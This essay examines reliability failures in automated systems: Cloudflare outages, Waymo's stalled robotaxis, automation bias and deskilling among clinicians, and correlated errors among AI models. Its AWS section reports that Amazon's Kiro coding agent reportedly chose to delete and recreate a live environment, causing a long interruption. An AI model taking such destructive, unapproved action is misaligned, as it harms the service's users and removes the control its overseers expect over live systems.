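The symptoms misled the engineers. Because they were updating the database gradually, some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This is unusual for an internal fault, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, which seemed to confirm this. Until 13:05 the engineers worked mainly on a storage service that was failing only because the routing software had failed. They distributed a good file at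 14:30 and restored the last services at 17:06. In the meantime, debugging tools had used so much processing power that they slowed the network, and a backlog of logins had overloaded the customers' control panel.

The first fault was an unstated assumption in the query, which the permissions change exposed. Automatic distribution spread the bad file to the whole network, and the resulting crash meant that a faulty input to one model made the traffic itself fail. Cloudflare later explained that it released software in monitored stages but sent configuration files everywhere within seconds, without those checks. A trial on a few machines would probably have exposed the bad file.

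Meyer (2025), in *CloudFlare outage*, attributes the incident to poor technical choices and asks where the "contracts" were. In programming, a contract states explicitly what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. If the program that built the file had guaranteed that it would contain no more than 200 features, the program could have rejected the bad file before sending it.

### Waymo's queue for human help

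Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver. When a traffic light loses power, the car's software treats the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company noticed no serious difficulty in the first hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose sharply, the answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

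Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that needed outside help under the regulator's definition, though some had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most crossings went well.

The city's experience was worse than those figures suggest. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that problems began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times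 and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

The power cut set off the incident, but the fault within Waymo was a confirmation rule that it had introduced for a smaller fleet and never adapted. The problem then spread as cars queued for confirmation. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reports. If all of them were on duty and each request took one minute (both are assumptions), they could answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, hardly any car would wait. If demand rose by a third, to 80, the queue would grow by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars would be blocking streets while they waited, the last of them for nearly three minutes.

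*Saturation* (2025), a post on software engineer Lorin Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, points out that Waymo had added the confirmation check for safety. It also notes that a company can't add human operators at short notice the way it can add computing power. The same power cut affected several things Waymo relied on. It darkened the signals, clogged the streets and hit Waymo's own facilities, so the company had already begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm.

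Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in the cars' requests for help and a way to signal to the cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

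### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider whose outage in October 2025 disrupted many services at once, had a much smaller interruption in mid-December. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, they said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

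In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error. It said a misconfigured role had given too much access, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI, which Amazon said had not affected AWS.

Amazon's rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Both accounts could be true, because the agent may have decided to delete the environment and been able to do so only because its role gave it too much access. If the newspaper's account is right, the first fault was the agent's decision. In Amazon's account, it was the excessive access. Either way, no second person had to approve the change, and Amazon has since required such reviews for access to live systems.

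Some tools may have been more likely than others to cause the interruption, even if any tool could have. An engineer with the same access might have hesitated before deleting a live environment. To settle the point, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with equal access make destructive changes, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

The interruption stayed small because AWS runs its regions separately and other services didn't depend on Cost Explorer. In March 2026 Amazon described a case on its retail website that had wider effects. An AI tool that only gave advice drew wrong information from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer followed the advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

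### Can well-run organisations avoid such accidents?

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that had few serious accidents despite running hazardous, tightly coupled systems. They examined air traffic control, American aircraft carriers and the electricity operations of Pacific Gas and Electric, the company whose substation burned in 2025. Such organisations became known as high-reliability organisations.

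The researchers found that staff in these organisations searched for small errors, reported their own mistakes, trained constantly and kept spare capacity. On an aircraft carrier, officers gave orders in the usual way when things were calm, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. If that is right, Perrow was wrong to think that an organisation can't combine central control with local freedom.

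Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He found a series of dangerous near misses, which officials had often played down instead of learning from them, although no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seems to favour the high-reliability view.

Cloudflare's response to its outages offers some support to both sides. In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented its November and December outages. High-reliability researchers describe this kind of learning, but it took about six months, and the December outage came before the company had finished. Organisations that look well prepared can still run out of a single resource they need during an event. Waymo had incident managers on duty around the clock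 and more than 100 specialists on call, yet the city still couldn't get through.

AI also makes the high-reliability approach harder to follow. An aircraft carrier's crew practises for years on equipment that changes slowly, whereas a provider may replace an AI model several times a year. Handing authority to the person who knows most is less useful when nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour. The approach is still very useful for what staff can control, such as spare capacity and rehearsals without the AI.

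Air traffic control suggests that the two theories fit together, because good staff are more effective when the design gives them time to act. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, so one pilot's mistake seldom endangers another aircraft before someone can correct it. Perrow thought this looser coupling was part of the reason the system had become safer.

### When safeguards add complexity

Adding parts can make a system more reliable, because many parts exist to catch errors. Suppose the 50-step job had a check after each step that corrected nine errors in ten. The checks would double the number of parts, but they would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raise the chance of finishing correctly from 61% to about 95%.

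The checks may also introduce errors. If they spoil 0.5% of correct steps, the chance of success is about 74%, which is still higher than with no checks. If they spoil more than about 0.9%, the job is more likely to succeed without them.

That calculation assumes each check's faults are independent of everything else, but they weren't in Cloudflare's next outage. On 5 December 2025, errors affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic for around 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), several factors had to combine for a customer to be affected. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the sequence. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they turned it off with a "kill switch", a control for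 quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on this type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years.

Public accounts exaggerate the harm that safeguards do, because a company publishes a long report when a safeguard causes an outage and much less when it prevents one. This outage therefore doesn't show that Cloudflare should remove the switch.

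Security updates pose a similar dilemma. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams have been rushing to fix flaws that AI has found, and that some of the fixes have caused outages. The updates remove known weaknesses but change systems faster than staff can test how the parts work together.

AI agents may also become safeguards. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to let agents respond first when software fails and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Tane has founded a company around the idea. Hochstein objects that agents are among the most complex software ever built, so they would add a very complex controller to an already complex system. But Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to focus on the faulty file. An agent that found it in ten minutes would have prevented most of the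 damage, though one that mistook the symptoms for an attack could have made the outage worse. It is safer to let an agent investigate freely but limit which changes it can make.

### How to tell complexity from a plain error

Perrow's theory is hard to test if people call a system complex only after it has failed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised it in the late 1990s for defining its main terms too loosely and for explaining only a small share of accidents. High-reliability research has a similar weakness, since an organisation may count as reliable mainly because it has been lucky.

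Finding several causes is not enough to blame complexity, because almost any accident has several in hindsight. Complexity is a better explanation when each part did what its designers intended, people who knew the system had not foreseen how the parts would interact, and no ordinary check on a single part would have prevented the accident. Records from before the accident, such as test plans and staff warnings, are the best evidence, because people tend to think an accident was predictable once it has happened.

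| Incident | Did each part work as intended? | Could staff have foreseen it? | Would one ordinary check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Mostly, but the query contained a hidden assumption | With difficulty, as it took a permissions change to expose the assumption | Yes, a size check or a staged release |
| Waymo | Yes, but the company had too few assistants for the demand | Yes, since a larger power cut would produce more requests | Probably, an alert that led to an earlier suspension |
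| AWS and Kiro | No, the role gave too much access | Yes, a senior AWS employee called it foreseeable, according to the Financial Times | Yes, approval by a second person |

By these tests, none of the incidents is a pure case of the kind of accident Perrow described. Cloudflare's comes closest, because the permissions change and the feature limit were each reasonable and did damage only together. The Waymo incident was largely a planning error that tight coupling made worse, and the AWS interruption looks like a plain error. The incidents are stronger evidence for tight coupling than for mysterious interactions, since in two of the three an understandable fault became serious because it spread or piled up faster than people could respond. Investigators who use Nancy Leveson's method of accident analysis don't have to choose between complexity and error, because they look for inadequate controls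 on the system instead.

Comparisons across many systems would be more convincing than single cases. Researchers could compare services with similar testing, staffing and age to see whether those with more connections or faster automatic links have larger failures. They could also compare the same service before and after a change in coupling. Cloudflare has made such a change by introducing staged releases for configuration files. If bad files still appear but reach only a few machines, then fast distribution was what made earlier ones so harmful.

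Counting major outages would be a poor way to run that test, because rare events cluster by chance. Surfing Complexity gives the example of 12 plane crashes that fall at random over a year. The chance that each month has exactly one is 12!/12¹², or about 1 in 18,600, so at least one month will almost certainly have two or more, even if flying has become no more dangerous. Cloudflare's two outages within three weeks are therefore weak evidence that its network had become less reliable. A year without a major outage would also prove little, since the company had gone six years without one as large as the one in November.

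## What goes wrong when operators are not trained for the AI they supervise?

Many vital services rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. A nurse can question a triage score, and a grid controller can reject a recommendation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why even capable and motivated people often do this job badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including dealing with failures of the automation. The machine also takes over the routine work that operators used to practise on.

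### How automation removes practice

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use. After years of watching a machine run the process, a once experienced operator may control it like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

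Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge thought that people would understand and remember little of what they learned in a classroom unless they also did practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time for that.

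Monitoring the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Some managers make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

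She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. The automated plants of her time still benefited from staff who had once run them by hand, experience that later generations would not have. A hospital that introduces AI triage today is in a similar position, because its senior nurses learned to rank patients without AI.

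Her paper draws its argument from earlier studies and includes no test of its own. It also predates language models, whose outputs are harder to check than those of the rule-following computers she described.

### Four separate problems

Untrained operators may not know the system's limits. If a nurse doesn't know that the triage software fills in a normal value for a missing blood pressure, she has little reason to distrust a low risk score. Boeing 737 MAX pilots were in a similar position because their training had left out a piece of flight-control software.

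Automation bias can lead even people who know the limits to accept a wrong output.

Deskilling is losing a skill by relying on a machine to do the task. A deskilled doctor may realise that an AI tool is wrong and still be unable to do better.

Finally, operators may lack the time or authority to intervene. An air traffic controller may spot an error too late to correct it, and a junior nurse may need a doctor's permission to overrule an AI's score. Training does little to fix this, because the organization that deploys the system decides how fast it acts and who may stop it.

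### Why staff learn to ignore alarms

Suppose an AI system screens patients for a dangerous condition that 1 in 1,000 of them has. It is right 95% of the time, on both real and harmless cases. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the condition and the system raises an alarm for 95 of them. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the other 99,900, which adds 4,995 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is:

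95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%, or about 1 in 54

A nurse who has heard that the system is 95% accurate would probably expect most alarms to be real, but she soon learns that most are false. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the staff spend about four and a half hours for every real case they find. A nurse who dismisses an alarm without checking it is right 98% of the time. But if the staff come to dismiss nine in ten alarms this way, they will find only 9 or 10 of the 95 real cases.

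Staff also learn to trust the system when it raises no alarm. Only 5 of the 94,910 patients without an alarm have the condition, or about 1 in 19,000. A nurse could work for years without meeting one of these missed cases, and stop looking for them. The same tool can therefore lead her to rely too much on the absence of an alarm, while also trusting its alarms too little.

About one in eight alerts from Epic's first sepsis model was correct, compared with 1 in 54 in this example. The rate was higher partly because sepsis was far more common among the Michigan patients than the condition is in this example.

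Training can teach staff what an alarm means and what to check next. If they follow every alarm with an independent test that is also right 95% of the time, the test will confirm about 90 real cases and 250 false ones, so more than one in four confirmed alarms will be real. Engineers can achieve more by cutting false alarms. If the system flagged 0.1% of harmless cases instead of 5%, about half the alarms would be real. Catching all 100 real cases instead of 95 would hardly help, because only 1 alarm in 51 would be real.

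### Trained doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had first taken a course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025).

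The 44 doctors then diagnosed six written cases. Half the doctors could consult sound recommendations from a language model. The other half could consult recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the cases. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice scored about 85%, and those with partly faulty advice scored about 73%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

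Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the faulty advice very probably caused the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. A doctor who sensibly ignored a wrong recommendation would still have lacked that help. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that a course on AI doesn't fully protect people, but it can't show whether the course helped.

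Doctors with the same kind of training can also benefit greatly from AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial with 60 trained doctors in Pakistan. Those with access to a language model scored about 71%, while those with only conventional resources scored 43%. That trial had no untrained group either. But if a tool helps this much, doctors have good reason to rely on it, which makes them more likely to miss its occasional errors.

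*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests warnings at the moment of decision instead of courses. According to Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, two groups of doctors see recommendations for six cases, half of them with planted errors. One group first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, and then a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence. These signals can help only if wrong recommendations tend to get lower confidence ratings. A wrong recommendation marked as high confidence might make doctors less careful.

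### Do doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use such software in some examinations. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

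The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that this share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the association remained after adjustment for other factors. But the researchers did not assign the periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

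A later Norwegian trial had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

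| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, five found them more often and two stayed about the same.

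The Norwegian trial weakens the case for lasting deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the uncertainty range, and that would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

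Pedersen and colleagues point to another difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore disappear once doctors go back to working without AI. That would help a hospital that gives up a tool permanently more than one whose tool fails suddenly. After a sudden failure, doctors would go straight from daily AI use to working without it, which is closer to the Polish situation.

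### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the car had a job much like that of someone who supervises AI in the control room of a vital service. She had to watch a system that usually worked and take over when it didn't.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report, found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed hard braking for a second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. By then it could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed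 it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test system's.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

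Uber had trained the operator in a course that lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests. Trainees also practised on a closed track with motorised dummies representing pedestrians. The investigators ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. They named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails.

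This broke Uber's ban on phone use at the wheel, but the job itself also seems to have been part of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the same rule, even though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to both watch the road and make notes on a tablet. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and fitted a camera that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. It also introduced annual recertification and added lessons on distraction. The NTSB welcomed the second operator and the camera as a first step towards better oversight.

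### Which training works?

Training for AI seems to be far from universal. In *Clinician of the Future 2025*, an international survey of doctors and nurses by the publisher Elsevier, only about 30% thought their institution did well at providing training. The survey measured satisfaction rather than attendance, so some of the other 70% may have taken a course and found it poor. It also covered only health care, so it is weak evidence about control rooms or banks.

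Teaching staff how AI works costs relatively little and helps when they don't know a tool's limits. Specific training works best. A nurse can act on a warning that a score is unreliable until she enters a blood pressure, but not on a warning that the model can make mistakes. The Pakistani doctors and the Uber operator show that people can learn about a system and still fail to supervise it.

Practice with planted errors addresses automation bias more directly. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to manage faults in a simulated industrial process with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced the risk of following wrong advice but didn't remove it. The experiment was small and took place in a laboratory, so it doesn't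 show how long the effect would last in a hospital.

Trainers should plant errors in exercises, not in live work. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trainees may also learn to distrust every recommendation if half of those in an exercise are wrong, as in the Pakistani trial's faulty group. Trainers can use such a high rate at first to show what errors look like, but should then make the errors rarer.

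Some courses combine the two methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then did an exercise with a chatbot. Students who start this early may have less experience of diagnosing without AI, and they need to learn to diagnose before they can learn to check a diagnosis.

Drills without the AI protect against deskilling and prepare staff for an outage. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process behaves on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a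 fixed response to each fault.

Neither colonoscopy study tested whether drills prevent deskilling. The case for drills rests mainly on the general finding that skills fade without use, and on the fact that staff can't fall back on a procedure they have never performed. A hospital could test the idea by giving some doctors regular sessions without AI and, a year later, comparing their unaided work with their colleagues'.

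### When the AI is better than its supervisor

When an AI is more accurate than its operator, overruling it can harm patients, so the assumption above that stepping in helps does not always hold. In such cases, training that only makes staff more suspicious of the AI could lead to deaths.

A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 strongly supports this objection. Their system, MAI-DxO, uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases correctly. Doctors managed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical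 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

Suppose a doctor with references supervises the system on 100 of the complex cases, and the two make errors independently. Both would be right in about 30 cases and both wrong in about 11. Only the AI would be right in 53, and only the doctor in 6. A doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would lose those 53 correct diagnoses to gain 6. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so the doctor would probably correct the AI in fewer than 6 cases.

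The study has limits that matter for supervision. The researchers used simulated cases, compared the system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists, and did not measure whether patients would have fared better. In a simulation, the system can get the facts of the case on request, while in a hospital somebody has to notice that a patient is confused and enter it in the record. AI's advantage over doctors can also be smaller elsewhere. In a study described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

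Even so, "use your own judgement" is poor advice for anyone who supervises a system this good. A doctor needs a better reason to overrule it than a different first impression. Good reasons include a fact the system didn't have, a wrong input, or a patient unlike those the developers built and tested it for. In the imaginary emergency department, the nurse who sees that a woman the software ranked low is grey and confused has information the software lacks. Her objection deserves more weight than that of a colleague who looks only at the software's data and disagrees.

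Operators also have options between obeying the AI and overruling it. A doctor who suspects sepsis despite a low score from the AI can order a blood test, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Cancelling a treatment the AI recommends is riskier, so it should require stronger evidence or a second opinion. For difficult cases, doctors can write down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's. This takes time, but it keeps them in practice and shows where the two diagnoses differ.

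The skills therefore differ from job to job, as these examples show:

| Operator | Good reason to question the AI | Action to take | What to practise without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | The patient looks much sicker than the score suggests, or a measurement is missing | Move the patient up and repeat the measurement | Ranking a full waiting room by hand |
| Grid controller | A recommendation relies on a sensor that conflicts with others nearby | Hold the current setting and check the sensor | Balancing supply and demand on a simulator |
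| Engineer who approves software changes | The change deletes something or affects more systems than the task requires | Block it and ask for a trial on a few machines | Finding a fault and restoring the previous version |

The deployer has to give operators the authority and enough time to take these actions. The EU's AI Act covers both AI literacy and human oversight, but a hospital that formally names a supervisor may still give that person 300 scores an hour to check. Bainbridge thought the response had to be automatic where a failure could do damage within seconds. She advised against building the process at all if engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

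## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

When people can't check an AI system quickly or well enough, a deployer can use a second AI system to check it. The imaginary hospital could run another company's triage model alongside its own and send a nurse to every patient the two models rank differently. But this works only if the models err on different patients. Suppose the hospital's records system, rather than the triage model, had filled in the missing blood pressure. Both models would then read the same false value, both would probably rank the woman near septic shock too low, and their agreement would reassure the staff.

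In what engineers call a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail, including backups that people had assumed were independent. AI models that share an input can fail this way. Models can also have correlated errors, which means they get the same cases wrong more often than they would by chance, because they learned from similar data or by similar methods.

### What a shared cause does to a vote

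Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time, and the hospital follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The first term covers cases where exactly two models err, and the second covers cases where all three do. The vote removes about six out of seven errors.

Now suppose that 30% of each model's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once. Reliability engineers handle this with the beta-factor method, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If p is each model's error rate, then q = (1 − β)p is the part that remains independent, and:

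P(majority wrong) ≈ βp + 3q² − 2q³

With p = 5% and β = 30%, the common cause alone contributes 1.5%. The independent errors add just under 0.4%, so the majority is wrong about 1.9% of the time. Adding more models barely helps, because they can outvote only the independent errors:

| Models voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if β = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
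| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Shared errors also make a second model less effective when it only checks the first one. If the two models' errors were independent, the second would be right on 95% of the cases the first gets wrong. With β at 30%, it would be right on only about two-thirds of them.

Even a small β, the share of failures that have a common cause, matters when there are many backups. If ten independent components each fail 1% of the time, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If 1% of each component's failures come from a cause that affects all ten, that probability rises to about 1 in 10,000. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led the work on such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

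The method is crude because it assumes that a common cause always affects every component, when some causes affect only two models out of five. The 30% is also invented, and the actual size of the effect depends on how much real systems overlap.

### Programs that different people wrote

Long before language models existed, software engineers hoped to make systems more reliable by having programs vote. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Swedish railways used a two-program version for signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Red is the safe signal, but this check misses any mistake that both programs make.

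*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different programs written for the same task fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students working separately each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

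The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Every common fault that the researchers found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so being taught in the same place doesn't explain the shared failures.

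About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which would improve each program but make the remaining errors more alike.

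Voting would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 700 failures for an average single program. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1, so an engineer who assumed independence would have got a system that failed over thirty times as often as expected.

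Knight and Leveson also drew a limited conclusion. They had tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and didn't claim that voting never works. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the original specification and agents from five vendors to produce 69 programs in three programming languages. The table compares the number of tests that two or more programs failed, using figures from Shape of Code's blog post on the two experiments, *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

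| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 23 by AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| 23 by AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| 23 by AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', and they failed together on fewer tests. But in Pascal and Rust, their joint failures were about 70 times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with 10 times for the students. The nearly equal totals in three languages suggest that the agents misunderstood the same parts of the problem regardless of language. All the agents also worked from the same specification, so an ambiguity in it could mislead them all.

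It is very hard to prove that highly reliable systems fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion runs, so a tester would need tens of billions of runs to check. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems require, and that the arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak.

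### How alike language models' errors are

Language models make enough mistakes for researchers to compare those mistakes directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

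When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and usually had more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This matters for a checking system because disagreement between two models can alert a person even when both are wrong, but there is no disagreement when they give the same wrong answer.

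When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate models. Having the same developer had a small effect, raising the matching rate by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after Kim and colleagues accounted for other characteristics. Models from different developers could also match closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

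The rate at which models' wrong answers match can overstate how much the models share a defect. Some wrong answers are nearly right, so good models may have good reasons to choose them, and sometimes the answer key itself may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in an earlier comparison failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions, and that on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer. A misprinted key could explain that agreement, which independent errors would almost never produce.

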